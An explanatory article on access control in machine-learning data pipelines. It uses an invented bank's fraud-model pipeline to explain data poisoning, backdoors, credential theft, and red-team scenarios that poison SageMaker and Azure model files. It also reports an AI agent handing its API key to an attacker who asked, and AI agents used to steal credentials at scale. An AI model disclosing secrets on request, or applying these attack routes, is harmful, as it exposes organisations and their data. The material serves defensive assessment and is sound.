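# Access control, identity and roles in machine-learning data pipelines: how weaknesses enable attacks and how to assess them

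## The data pipeline, its accounts and the classical security test

In machine learning, an algorithm derives a program's rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them. The result is a model, a large set of numerical parameters that turns an input, such as a card payment, into an output, such as a fraud score. The model's data pipeline is the set of systems and steps that carry the examples from their sources to training. People and programs act in the pipeline through accounts, whose permissions determine who can read the examples and who can change them.

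Access control therefore affects how a model behaves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) explains, in joint guidance with American, British and New Zealand agencies, that a model learns its decision logic from data, so an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. Ordinary software is less exposed to this risk. Someone who alters records in a bank's database produces wrong balances but does not change the program that computes them.

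### One record on its way to the model

Papers divide the pipeline into different numbers of stages. *Landseer* (2026), a paper on defences for machine learning, uses four: data processing, training, testing and deployment. *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, splits data processing into collection and cleaning, and adds the retirement of the model. It also distinguishes a model owner, who has the task to solve, from a model builder, who designs the solution, and a data collector, who sources the data. These may be three departments of one company or three separate companies. The finer division is more useful for security because the data change hands between the steps. Here, data acquisition means collecting, buying or labelling the data, and data preparation means parsing, cleaning, joining and transforming them for training.

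In this invented example, a bank retrains a fraud-detection model every night on recent card payments. Its pipeline has three stores, for raw events, labels and curated data. An identity is an account under which a person, program or AI agent acts in a system. The pipeline has seven identities, of which four belong to people and three are service accounts, meaning identities that programs use.

| Identity | Holder | Intended task | Intended to write |
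|---|---|---|---|
| Contract labeller | Person at an outside firm | Marks payments as fraudulent or legitimate | Labels |
| Data engineer | Employee | Maintains the delivery of events and the preparation code | Raw events |
| Data scientist | Employee | Designs the training code | None of the three stores |
| Read-only analyst | Employee | Compiles reports from curated data | Nothing |
| Preparation job | Program | Cleans and joins events and labels | Curated data |
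| Training job | Program | Fits the model | The model file |
| Code-deployment account | Program | Installs approved versions of both jobs | Program code |

Suppose someone pays 48 euros for a train ticket at 09:14. The bank's payment system, which is outside the pipeline, sends a record of the payment to the raw-events store, with the amount, time, merchant and card number. The data engineer maintains this transfer. A few days later the cardholder disputes the charge. The contract labeller opens the case in a labelling tool and writes "fraud" against the payment's reference number in the label store.

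The preparation job starts at one in the morning. It reads the event and the label, discards malformed records, joins the two by reference number and replaces the card number with derived quantities, such as how many payments the card made in the preceding hour. It then writes the finished row to the curated store. Two hours later, the training job reads the curated rows, sets some aside for testing, fits a new model to the rest and saves it. If the new model scores high enough on the test rows, it screens payments from that morning on.

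The design depends on two rules: only the labeller should write labels, and only the preparation job should write curated data. The bank's actual role assignments may break these rules, because an identity can often reach a store through another identity.

### What the accounts are there to protect

Security assessors judge any IT system against three goals, and *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) applies the same three to machine learning. Confidentiality means that data are protected against unauthorised access. The bank loses it if a stranger uses the analyst's password to read customers' payment histories. Integrity means that data are complete, correct and free from tampering. Someone who secretly changes a "fraud" label to "legitimate" violates it. Availability means that people can use data and services as intended, which they cannot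 do if a flood of malformed events stops the preparation job.

Machine-learning researchers and security specialists use some terms differently. Machine-learning researchers call an attack one on availability if it causes so many errors that the model becomes useless, although, as Berghoff and colleagues point out, the underlying damage is to integrity. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that machine-learning researchers also tend to write "privacy" where security specialists write "confidentiality". A bank that receives reports from both its security team and its model team can easily misread either one.

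Access control serves these goals in two steps. Authentication uses a credential, such as a password, key or token, to check that whoever presents an identity is entitled to it. Authorization then determines what that identity may do. A thief who has the labeller's password can pass authentication and receive the labeller's permissions, even though authorization is working correctly. *SecMLOps* (2026), a framework for securing the whole machine-learning life cycle, therefore calls for strong authentication for processes as well as users, along with regular reviews of permissions. Processes need this attention because the preparation job logs in unattended at one in the morning, so its credential has to be stored where a program can read it.

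Most organisations use role-based access control, in which an administrator groups permissions into a named role, such as "labeller", and assigns the role to identities. An identity can use a permission only through a role that it holds, that it is authorized for, and that carries the permission. Roles can also include other roles. This saves a lot of work, because a new labeller needs one role assignment instead of perhaps forty separate permissions. However, no single role definition shows an identity's effective permission, meaning what it can do once all its roles, limits and denials combine, so somebody has to compute it.

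Least privilege is the principle that each identity should have only the permissions its task needs. A NIST draft (2026) on securing predictive AI extends it from users to services, models and pipelines. Judging which permissions are harmless is harder in machine learning than in ordinary software. Isaac and Reno (2023), two Ericsson engineers, give the example of permission to query a model in their primer *AI Product Security*. With enough queries, an attacker can begin to reconstruct the model or infer whether a particular person's data was used to train it, even though the permission looks harmless.

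Separation of duties requires different identities for steps that a single identity could abuse if it performed them all. In the bank's pipeline, it lets an auditor check the curated store against the label store. If a payment is marked "legitimate" in the curated data and "fraud" in the label store, the auditor can see that something went wrong between the two. An identity that could write to both stores could hide this by making the labels match.

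### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

Data poisoning means changing training data to alter the behaviour of the resulting model. An attacker who relabels enough fraudulent payments as legitimate teaches a bank's fraud-detection model to let similar payments through. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit of 100 when a yellow sticky note is on it, and reads every other sign correctly. In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that a finished model handles wrongly, without altering its training, for instance by splitting a theft into amounts that the model scores as safe.

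The attacks open to an attacker depend on what the attacker controls, and Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on this basis. Their categories fit the seven identities fairly well. Someone with the labeller's account controls the labels but cannot change payment amounts or times. The preparation job's account gives control over whole training records, and the training job's account over the model's parameters. The code-deployment account gives control over source code, which in their taxonomy is another way to plant a backdoor.

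They also observe that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of data both in training, to plant the trigger, and in operation, to present it. In some applications, presenting the trigger is difficult because the attacker has to get a doctored image in front of a particular camera. With a fraud model it is easy, because anybody with a card can submit a payment. Protection then depends almost entirely on who can write to the training data, and poisoning can work with a small number of altered records.

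### What each kind of test examines

NIST's guide to classical assessments, *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), predates most of this research. It defines an assessment as finding out how effectively a system, procedure or person meets specific security objectives. Assessors do this by testing, examining documents and settings, and interviewing staff. At the bank, they would list the accounts and their permissions, compare configurations with policy, scan for known software flaws, read the logs, check important files for unexpected changes and try to break in. For an internal test, they usually start with a general user's access and try to gain permissions beyond those assigned, which is called privilege escalation.

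Scarfone and colleagues note that testers have limited time and avoid techniques that might disrupt operations, while attackers have neither constraint. Hands-on testing is also less likely than examination to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration. Even for ordinary networks, they recommend combining techniques because none gives a complete picture alone.

A model test, by contrast, examines how the model behaves on inputs that the tester chooses. The basic version measures the model's accuracy on a holdout set, a portion of labelled data kept out of training. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that the holdout set is usually assumed to come from the same distribution as the training data. In more demanding versions, testers also craft inputs to provoke errors, as an evasion attacker would.

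A thief with the labeller's password could log in during office hours and, working at the labeller's usual pace, mark disputed payments at one merchant as legitimate. A classical assessor would find an account that authenticated properly, a role that permits writing labels, up-to-date software, and log entries that look like ordinary labelling. A check for changed files helps little, since it compares a file with a known good version and the label store changes every day. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision cryptographically. That would expose a change by an outsider without a key, but not this one if the thief had also stolen the labeller's signing key. The assessor may well make the valuable finding that a password alone is too weak a safeguard for this account, but the permission table cannot show that the labels are false.

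The model test would probably catch crude poisoning. Berghoff and colleagues expect an attack that degrades the model overall to show up in testing as a loss of accuracy. An attack that degrades it only on a subset, such as stop signs or a single merchant, affects a small part of the test set and is harder to see, so they advise choosing the metrics carefully.

A backdoor is harder to detect with a clean holdout set because its trigger may never appear there. If the trigger occurs naturally in a fraction q of payments, a holdout set of n payments contains it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a trigger that occurs once in ten million payments and a holdout set of 100,000, that probability is about one per cent. Even if the trigger appears once, the resulting wrong answer lowers measured accuracy by only a thousandth of a percentage point.

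Another problem with the bank's set-up is that its training job draws the holdout rows from the same curated store as the training rows. False labels that entered upstream are therefore in both sets, and a model that has learned to reproduce them is scored as correct each time it does.

The testers also cannot rely on inspecting the model. Nobody can readily translate the millions of parameters in a deep neural network into reasons, so Berghoff and colleagues conclude that defenders can essentially detect an attack only from wrong behaviour. Testing every input is impossible too. Berghoff and colleagues calculate that LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, already has 2⁶²⁷² possible inputs. They also report that decision trees and rule lists, which people can read, often outperform complex models on tabular data, so the bank may have an easier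 task than a carmaker.

The opposite failure, a sound model in an open pipeline, is as plausible. The bank's model passes every test on Tuesday because nobody has altered anything yet, but the analyst's supposedly read-only account can write to the curated store. By Wednesday there is a new model, and Tuesday's result no longer applies. Berghoff and colleagues note that when systems train continually on fresh data, findings about robustness hold for only one version, and the attacker may get more chances to poison the training data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore wants verification repeated whenever new data or user feedback enters the model.

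Such gaps are easy to overlook because the literature treats machine-learning attacks and platform attacks separately. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. This boundary is reasonable for a taxonomy, but if a bank divides its two tests the same way, it may be that neither team follows a stolen credential all the way to the trained model.

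### The supply chain as a whole

The 2020 article by Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, who worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), is an early attempt to close this gap. They examine each phase of an AI system's life (planning, data acquisition, training, evaluation and operation) for both classical and AI-specific weaknesses. Earlier surveys had mostly dealt with attacks on the model and countermeasures inside it.

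A developer who starts from a pre-trained network or a software framework may inherit a backdoor from it before acquiring any data. Developers who build their own dataset have more control, but they have to check automated labelling routines, the reliability of the people who label by hand, and random samples of the results. Ready-made datasets give attackers more opportunities. Honest mistakes can affect as many as 30 per cent of their labels, which would make a few malicious labels difficult to find.

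For the training phase, the article describes intruders who add poisoned data, change the settings of the training algorithm or overwrite the model's parameters. These attacks require extensive access to the developer's infrastructure, so the article proposes traditional countermeasures: integrity protection for intermediate results, thorough logging and checks on staff.

They conclude that no single protective measure suffices, because each kind has limits, and that developers must combine measures at several levels to reach even a minimum of security. Attackers who knew how a defence worked had repeatedly got round the published defences inside AI systems, and no general defence against evasion existed. Hashes and digital signatures can show that data have not changed since someone signed them, but they are evidence that the content is sound only if the source was trustworthy. Background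 checks reduce the risk from insiders but don't protect against a poisoned dataset from a supplier. Defences within the model are still worthwhile as the last line of protection.

A sensible attacker takes the easiest route to the goal, which may not involve the AI system at all, and turns to more exotic methods once the defender has closed the easier ones. For the bank, this suggests checking how secure the labeller's password is before considering mathematically optimised payments.

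The negative half of the conclusion is better supported, because it rests on a record of proposed defences that other researchers later broke. The positive half, that a combination does markedly better, is a reasoned judgement, since the article is a review with no experiment measuring the gain. The article also concentrates on integrity and takes most of its examples from computer vision, so it includes little about what an intruder can learn just by reading a pipeline.

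Official guidance has since moved in the same direction. BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) pairs technical tests with document-based ones, which would suit a bank like the one in the example. According to usd's *A5* (2026), a notice from a German security consultancy, BSI published a draft audit framework for AI systems in general in July 2026 and took comments until the end of August. NIST is adapting its catalogue of ordinary security controls to AI, and its draft for predictive systems links controls to the attacks in NIST's taxonomy. The candidate controls include least privilege, event logging, restrictions on who may make changes, and penetration testing. However, the draft assumes that an organisation already has a moderate baseline of conventional controls, so it offers less to one that has lost track of its accounts and credentials.

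## How stolen, shared and forgotten credentials open the pipeline

An employee created the key that the bank's preparation job uses every night, and perhaps nobody has looked at it since. Every credential is issued, stored, used, renewed and revoked. An attacker can exploit a mistake at any of these stages, sometimes years later.

### From issue to revocation

When a credential is issued, an administrator or an automated service creates it and ties it to an identity. The usual mistake at this stage is to give it too much access. Developers on GitHub, a site that hosts program code, can create a personal access token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. A classic token may stay valid for a long time and give access to everything its owner can reach. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a stolen token that gave intruders broad access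 to one company's code, and recommends tokens that are limited to named repositories and expire soon.

An organization can also issue a credential to the wrong person. Google Cloud reports that members of one criminal group posed as employees and persuaded IT help desks to reset passwords and second login factors.

Attackers find credentials on shared drives, internal wikis and workstations, in public code repositories and in data leaked from earlier breaches, according to *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins's account of attacks on training systems. Hawkins is a member of X-Force Red, an IBM team that companies hire to attack their systems. Data scientists do much of their work in Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix runnable code with results and comments. The code needs a login to fetch data, and the quickest solution is to type the password into the notebook, where anyone who can open it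 can read it. Code repositories have the same problem, and they also keep old versions, so a key deleted from the current code is still in the history.

A common alternative is to store keys in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. This keeps the keys out of the code but does not protect them from an intruder who can run commands on the same machine. Hawkins reports that environment variables on training machines frequently hold logins to other parts of the pipeline.

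Sharing an account causes problems while the account is in use. Suppose the bank saves some work by letting the preparation job and the training job log in as one service account. That account needs write access to both the curated store and the model file. Someone who takes over the training job, which should write only the model, can then also change the training rows. The log records both jobs under one name, so an investigator cannot easily tell which job changed a row. The key is also harder to replace, because both jobs have to switch at the same moment or one of them fails.

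Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen copy works. If an organisation replaces a key every T days and a thief copies it at a random moment, the copy works for T/2 days on average. That is 45 days for a key with a 90-day life and half an hour for a token that lasts an hour. A stolen key that never expires works until someone notices the theft. Google Cloud describes intruders who entered a company's systems in late 2025 using Amazon cloud keys that had probably leaked in a 2022 incident at a password-management provider. Replacing a key only helps if the organisation also disables the old one. It may leave both working for a few days so that no job breaks, then forget to disable the old key.

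The bank can revoke access only if somebody knows that it should end. The personnel department can tell the IT department when an employee leaves, but the bank may not hear when the contract labeller leaves the outside firm, and the firm has no control over accounts in the bank's systems. Even if the bank disables the labeller's login, tokens that the labeller created may still work, and so will the password of any shared account that the labeller used.

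Suppliers are slow to fix weak passwords and excessive permissions. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual analysis of security incidents from nearly a hundred contributing organisations, reports that half of these problems found in third parties' cloud accounts were still open after almost eight months. A contractor may also misuse access that is still current. Google Cloud reports cases in which criminals paid contractors for browser logs containing session cookies, small pieces of data that show a website that the user has already logged in.

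Revoking a stolen credential, even promptly, protects a training pipeline less than it protects other systems. It stops the thief from adding more false labels, but those already written stay in the store, and the next night's model is trained on them.

### Service accounts and AI agents

The routines for managing people's accounts mostly do not cover service accounts. When a person joins, changes jobs or leaves, somebody is prompted to review their access, but the preparation job has no such events. Its account also cannot rely on login approval by phone, because a program cannot give that approval. If the data engineer who set up the job resigns, the account has to keep working, and it may be unclear who is then responsible for it. Whoever is on duty also has a good reason not to replace the account's key, since a mistake would mean no new fraud model in the morning.

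Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, argue that companies have spent three decades building identity management around people and have not extended it to machine identities. They put the ratio of machine to human identities at more than 80 to 1, and in their glossary at up to 144 to 1. These ratios depend on whether every token and device counts as an identity, so they are better evidence of a large problem than of its exact size.

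Service accounts have one advantage for a defender, which is that their activity is much more regular than people's. The preparation job connects from the same machine at the same hour and reads the same tables, so a login from another machine at a different time should stand out, provided somebody has set up an alert.

AI agents lose that advantage. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses each next action to complete a task. The bank might use one to investigate malformed payment records and propose corrections to the preparation code. It would need read access to raw events and some access to the code repository. Kurtz and Krawiecka note that agents do several things earlier software mostly did not: they call outside tools under their own identity, carry out long sequences of steps without returning to a person, pass tasks and credentials to other agents, and keep information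 from one session to the next. Their main concern is that a series of individually permitted steps may add up to something that is not permitted. The bank's agent might be allowed to read customers' payments to diagnose an error and to write to a list of open problems that outside contractors can see. If it copies an example payment into the list, it discloses customer data without exceeding any single permission.

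Agents also take direction from text, so an attacker may be able to change what an agent does just by getting text in front of it, whereas changing what the preparation job does requires changing its code or settings. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes how an attacker found an exposed control page for an agent belonging to METR, an AI research organisation, asked the agent for the key to its model provider, and received it. The attacker used the key for about three weeks, consuming credits that METR valued at around $600,000. Google Cloud investigated another case, in which malicious software on a developer's computer used the AI tool already installed there to look for configuration files.

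An agent in the pipeline needs its own identity. If it runs under a data engineer's login, it has all of the engineer's permissions, and the logs record its actions as the engineer's.

### Seven attacks on training environments

Hawkins's account is useful because X-Force Red carried out the seven scenarios it describes during client engagements. The scenarios involve Azure ML and SageMaker, which are Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services for training models, and MLflow, a program that tracks training runs and keeps a registry of finished models. SageMaker stores its model files in S3, Amazon's general file storage. Hawkins states the minimum permissions for scenarios 4, 5 and 6. For the others, the table lists the permissions that the steps imply.

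| Scenario | Starting credential | Minimum permissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data scientist's Azure ML login, taken from a workstation | Implied: open a notebook | Login to the MLflow server, in plain text in the notebook |
| 2 | The MLflow login from scenario 1 | Implied: list and download models | Theft of model files |
| 3 | Personal access token for a code repository, found on a file share | Implied: read and change the code | Control of a SageMaker machine |
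| 4 | Amazon cloud key, found in a public GitHub account | Full access to SageMaker | Highest-level control of a notebook's machine |
| 5 | Amazon cloud key, found in a public GitLab account | Read-only access to SageMaker and S3 | Theft of model files |
| 6 | Compromised Amazon cloud key | Read-only access to SageMaker, read and write access to S3 | Control of the machine that runs the deployed model |
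| 7 | Data scientist's Azure token, obtained by phishing | Implied: download and replace model files | The same, on Azure ML |

In the first two scenarios, a single line in a notebook connects two systems, each with its own access control. An assessor who checked the Azure ML roles and the MLflow accounts separately could find no problems in either. The attack was difficult to begin, though, because the attacker reached the data scientist's workstation only after phishing an employee and gaining elevated rights in the company's central directory of Windows accounts.

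The third scenario needs no SageMaker permission. The attacker edits a project file in the code repository. Training environments commonly fetch updated code and run it automatically, and where they do not, a member of staff will probably do so eventually. The attacker's commands then run on the training machine with that machine's access, and its environment variables may hold further credentials. At the bank, anyone who can change the preparation code can therefore act as the preparation job. In the fourth scenario, the attacker reaches a similar machine by attaching a script that runs whenever a notebook's machine starts.

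Read-only access is enough to steal a model in the fifth scenario. The sixth adds only permission to write to S3. The SageMaker role is still read-only, so a reviewer who checked only that role would wrongly conclude that the holder can't change a model.

In the sixth and seventh scenarios, which Hawkins calls model poisoning, the attacker adds a command to the model file rather than altering training data. The models were saved in pickle, a Python file format that can run commands when a program loads the file, so the attacker's command runs on the machine where the company deploys the model. What the model has learned need not change. None of the other five scenarios alters training data either. The third and fourth lead to machines that may hold training data, so they show that an intruder can get to where data poisoning would be possible, but they don't test how it would affect a model.

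The stated minimums are also coarse, because they refer to Amazon's ready-made permission sets. "Full access to SageMaker" includes much that the fourth scenario does not use. Hawkins's query for detecting that attack looks for five operations: listing notebook machines, creating a start-up script, updating a machine, stopping it and starting it. A custom role that allows little more than those five would probably be enough for the attack, and could look quite modest in a review.

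We can't estimate how common such openings are from these scenarios. Hawkins does not give the number of clients or failed attempts, and a firm that sells attack simulations has little reason to dwell on failures. But the scenarios show that these routes work against real companies, which is what an assessor planning a test needs to know.

### How often credentials are the way in

The best-known data on breaches no longer support the common claim that stolen credentials are the main way into an organisation. Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Leaving aside employees' errors and misuse, attackers first got in through a software flaw in 31 per cent of cases and by abusing credentials in 13 per cent. A year earlier the figures were 20 and 22 per cent.

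Part of the change comes from a new counting method. Verizon now separates out pretexting, in which an attacker uses an invented story to talk someone into granting access, and which often overlaps with credential abuse. Under the old method, credential abuse would stand at 16 per cent, so reclassification accounts for three points of the nine-point fall. Verizon also collected more data in bulk this year from large extortion campaigns, and a campaign that uses one flaw against hundreds of companies can noticeably change the totals. Even so, these two factors cannot fully account for a lead of 31 to 16.

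The lead is smaller in finance, the industry of the invented bank. There, 22 per cent of breaches began with software flaws, 20 per cent with phishing and 15 per cent with credential abuse. Since many phishing messages ask for a password, some of the cases counted as phishing are also credential thefts.

Verizon finds credential abuse at some point in 39 per cent of breaches, which is three times its share as the first step and more than any other method of access Verizon tracks. This makes sense because a software flaw typically gives an intruder one machine and the permissions of one program, and the credentials on that machine are the simplest way to the next. CIS, a non-profit that publishes secure configuration standards, reports in *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that 83 per cent of the privilege-escalation incidents in Verizon's data involved no software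 flaw. Intruders also steal credentials in 28 per cent of breaches.

Verizon also looked for credential leaks at organisations that later became known as victims of ransomware, in which criminals typically encrypt or steal data and demand payment. Some 73 per cent had suffered a leak within the previous year, and half of those had one within the previous 95 days. This is weaker evidence that leaks lead to attacks than it appears, because two or three unrelated leaks a year would produce a similar median. If an organisation has k leaks a year at random times, the median gap between the latest leak and an unrelated attack is 365 × (1 − 2^(−1/k)) days, or 107 days for two leaks and 75 for three.

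Many training pipelines run in the cloud, where the evidence is mixed on how often attackers get in through credentials. Google Cloud reports that in the second half of 2025, attackers who compromised its customers entered through software in 44.5 per cent of cases and through weak or absent credentials in 27.2 per cent. The credentials share had been 47.1 per cent in the first half of the year. Google Cloud also reports on the cloud incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled across providers in the second half. Attackers entered through identity problems in 83 per cent of those incidents and through software flaws in only 2 per cent.

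These figures describe different populations. The first includes many automated break-ins by people who want computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and scanning for a known flaw suits that purpose. Mandiant's clients mostly call for help after data theft. Its category of identity problems is also very broad. It includes deceptive phone calls and compromised suppliers, while stolen credentials alone were the way in for 21 per cent of cases. Theft of a particular company's training data is more like Mandiant's cases, so identity is probably still the likelier way into a cloud pipeline, although it no longer is for organisations in general.

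Credential theft has become faster. In September 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that took thousands of credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker first broke into one organisation's cloud systems and then built a team of AI agents from a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions. The agents scanned for weaknesses and collected credentials, and they solved technical problems without an operator. Biometric Update adds that their requests came from legitimate network addresses because they worked from inside the victim's systems. This weakens Hawkins's recommendation to accept connections to notebooks and model storage only from approved addresses.

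The group also found a server where another operator kept more than 23,800 secrets, including keys for cloud platforms and AI services, with a working dashboard to sort and check them. An operator who can test keys in bulk does not need to know in advance which ones open a training pipeline, so a leaked key seems unlikely to go unused just because it is obscure.

### What short-lived tokens, federation and multi-factor login leave open

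The simplest improvement is to move keys out of notebooks and code into a secret manager, a service that stores them encrypted and releases them to approved identities. The notebook then contains code that requests the key instead of the key itself. However, anyone who can run the notebook under an approved identity can still get the key, which may work for years.

Short-lived tokens deal with the second problem. The preparation job proves its identity to a token service, which issues a token that has a limited purpose and expires after perhaps an hour. A thief who finds the token in a log file after that can't use it. Biometric Update reports that NIST recommends this approach for AI agents, with tokens that only the intended recipient will accept. NIST's reasoning is that a static key does not show who is presenting it.

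A compromised machine can still request fresh tokens. If an intruder has altered the preparation code, the job requests its token at one in the morning as usual. The identity and machine are both correct, so the token service issues one, and issues another when the first expires. Cancelling a token therefore achieves almost nothing, and the defender has to cut off the machine or the identity. Even a single one-hour token lasts long enough for an intruder to change a few hundred rows.

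The job must also prove its identity to the token service. If it uses a stored key to do this, an attacker can steal that key instead. Workload identity federation removes the need to store a permanent cloud key by letting one platform confirm a program's identity to another. When a job runs on GitHub, for instance, GitHub issues a signed statement identifying the job's repository and workflow. The cloud provider checks the signature and compares the statement with a rule the customer has set, such as "only the deployment workflow of this repository". If the statement satisfies the rule, the provider issues a temporary token for a particular role.

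The provider therefore trusts anyone who can start or alter a job on the first platform. Google Cloud describes a 2025 case in which attackers planted a credential-stealing program in Nx, a popular software package. A developer's code editor installed it during a routine update, and the program took the developer's GitHub token. A criminal group used the token to explore the company's repositories, extracted a service account's credentials, and used that account to obtain temporary Amazon cloud tokens through the federation. The role behind those tokens could create other roles, so the group made itself an administrator. It copied stored files and destroyed production servers. The group went from the stolen token to full control in less than 72 hours.

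Federation worked as designed here, and no permanent cloud key leaked. The company lost control because the chain began with a long-lived GitHub token and ended with an over-broad role. Google Cloud advises giving the federated identity very little access of its own, and requiring a second approval or a time limit for operations such as creating roles. The bank's code-deployment account would be the first place to apply this advice.

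Multi-factor login requires something besides the password, such as a code from a phone or a touch on a hardware key. It would stop a thief who has only the labeller's password, but attackers can get around the weaker forms in several ways. Some send repeated approval requests until the user gets tired and accepts one. Hardware keys and passkeys prevent this, and they also protect against fake login pages because they work only on the genuine site.

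Second factors do not prevent every attack. In device-code phishing, the technique behind Hawkins's seventh scenario, the attacker starts a login on their own device and receives a short code. The attacker persuades the victim to enter the code on the provider's real login page, where the victim completes every factor correctly. The provider then sends the token to the attacker. A hardware key does not obviously help, since the page is genuine. Second factors also do not protect a session cookie or token stolen after login. Google Cloud reports that one group used tokens from Drift, a sales application, to export bulk data from many companies' customer records without logging in as anybody.

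Many organisations have more basic weaknesses than these. In one of Verizon's datasets, 37 per cent of organisations had at least one administrator account on a cloud infrastructure service with multi-factor login switched off.

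## How role assignments give people and programs more reach than intended

The list of permissions on an account can leave out much of what its holder can reach. For example, a bank would probably worry less about a stolen password if it belonged to an analyst rather than a data engineer, because the analyst's account should only be able to read curated payments, even though the thief may be able to use it to reach more.

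### Adding up the rules

Cloud platforms work out an identity's effective permission in broadly the same way. They combine everything that its roles grant, keep only what any permission limit allows, and remove whatever a rule explicitly denies. If G₁ to Gₙ are the sets of permissions that the identity's n roles grant, L is the set that the limit allows and D is the denied set, the effective permission is:

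E = ((G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ … ∪ Gₙ) ∩ L) \ D

Suppose the analyst's reporting role lets them read curated data and run queries. The analyst also helped with technical support last year and still holds a support role, which lets them write curated data, change machine settings, and open a shell (a window for typing commands) on a running machine. A limit on all reporting staff prevents them from changing machine settings, and a rule added after an audit stops the analyst from writing curated data. The analyst can still read curated data, run queries, and open a shell.

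Permission systems differ between cloud providers, so a reviewer who knows one platform can misjudge another. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, a resource inherits every policy set above it, such as those on the project that contains it. (IAM, identity and access management, is the usual name for a cloud provider's permission system.) Giving someone a narrow role on one dataset therefore doesn't reduce their access if they already hold a broad role on the whole project. On Amazon's cloud, some resources have their own policies that grant access regardless of the requester's role, so a list of someone's roles may not show all their access. Tokens may also have a scope, which limits the services that will accept them, regardless of what the role allows.

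Even if the bank calculates the analyst's effective permission correctly, it may miss a way for the analyst to change curated data. The analyst's permission does not include writing curated data, and a rule expressly forbids it. But if the analyst opens a shell on the machine that runs the preparation job, commands typed there can run under the job's identity, which is allowed to write to the curated store. The rule does not block those commands because it applies only to requests made under the analyst's own identity.

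### Acting through another identity

A program in the cloud usually gets its identity from the machine it runs on. An administrator attaches a service account to the machine, and programs running on it request short-lived tokens from the metadata service, which the machine can query at an internal address. Anyone who controls the machine can request the same tokens.

Someone can also use the preparation job's identity without its credential, for example by editing the job's script, as in Hawkins's attack through a code repository, or by starting a new machine and attaching the job's identity to it, which gives the machine the job's permissions. On a role list, the permissions needed for either method look like ordinary technical permissions over scripts and machines, with no mention of training data.

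A user can also misuse a privileged program without taking control of it, by getting it to do something the user isn't allowed to do directly. A program misused this way is called a confused deputy. Suppose the bank adds a service that saves analysts' reports as tables, and gives it write access to the whole curated store for simplicity. If an analyst asks it to save a report under the name of the model's training table, the service overwrites that table. Its code contains no error in the usual sense, but it uses its own permission and never checks the analyst's. The bank could limit the service's write access to a separate area for reports, or have the service pass on the analyst's identity so that the store checks the analyst's permission.

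Managed cloud services raise the same problem on a larger scale because they are designed to run jobs on a customer's behalf. Google Cloud states that a training job on its machine-learning platform acts with its own identity, and that the permissions of this identity, not those of the person who started the job, determine which data the job can reach. If the job's identity has more permissions than that person, they can gain permissions by starting a job.

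### Five writers where the bank intended one

The design of the bank's pipeline allows only the preparation job to write curated data. Its actual set-up has four shortcuts.

The analyst can open a shell on the job's machine because of the old support role. The data scientist can change the job's script, which the job fetches from a code repository every night. The repository normally requires a colleague to approve each change, including the data engineer's, but the data scientist set up the repository and can skip approval as its administrator. The code-deployment account installs the job's image, a package of its libraries and system files, and can install an unapproved one. The data engineer can attach any of the pipeline's identities to a new machine, which is useful for repairs.

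These facts form a directed graph. An arrow runs from one identity to another if the first can act as the second without anyone else's help, and from an identity to a store if the identity can write there. Any identity with a path of arrows to the curated store is an effective writer of that store. The easiest way to find these identities is to start at the store and follow the arrows backwards.

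| Effective writer | Route to the curated store | Change that closes the route |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation job | Writes directly | None, since this is its task |
| Analyst | Shell on the job's machine | Withdraw the support role |
| Data scientist | Job's script | Make approval compulsory for administrators too |
| Code-deployment account | Job's image | Run only images that a reviewer has signed |
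| Data engineer | Job's identity on a new machine | Withdraw permission to attach this identity |

The store has five effective writers. Withdrawing the support role protects the store from a thief with the analyst's password, but not from one with the data scientist's. The bank has to make all four changes to get back to one writer.

Closing one route does not remove an identity's access if it has another. Suppose the repository also holds the instructions that the code-deployment account follows, and the data scientist can edit them. The data scientist can then reach the job through that account, so requiring approval for the script alone still leaves five writers. If the bank also requires signed images, the deployment account and the data scientist both lose their routes, leaving three writers.

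The count should cover identities rather than roles. If thirty analysts held the support role, the store would have 34 effective writers, and each is another account an attacker could steal. If every account had an independent 2 per cent chance of compromise in a year, the chance that an attacker got at least one writer would be 2 per cent with one writer and 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent, with five. Real accounts differ in their risk of compromise, and those risks are not independent. The analyst's account may well be easier to steal than the others, because the bank thinks of it as harmless and guards it less closely.

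The labeller is not one of the five effective writers, even though every label ends up in a curated row. The labeller can choose only one value in the rows for disputed payments, and the preparation job controls how that value is used. The job could reject labels that arrive too fast, or compare them with a second labeller's. An effective writer can change any part of any row after any such checks have run. If influence through data counted as an arrow, the count would be useless because it would include everyone with a payment card, since each payment creates a raw event.

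The two problems also need different remedies. An administrator can close a permission path by changing a role, but the bank needs the labeller's labels, so it can only check their content. The two problems overlap if a flaw in the preparation job lets a malformed record run commands, because whoever supplies the record then gains a permission path as well.

### A read-only role on Google's platform

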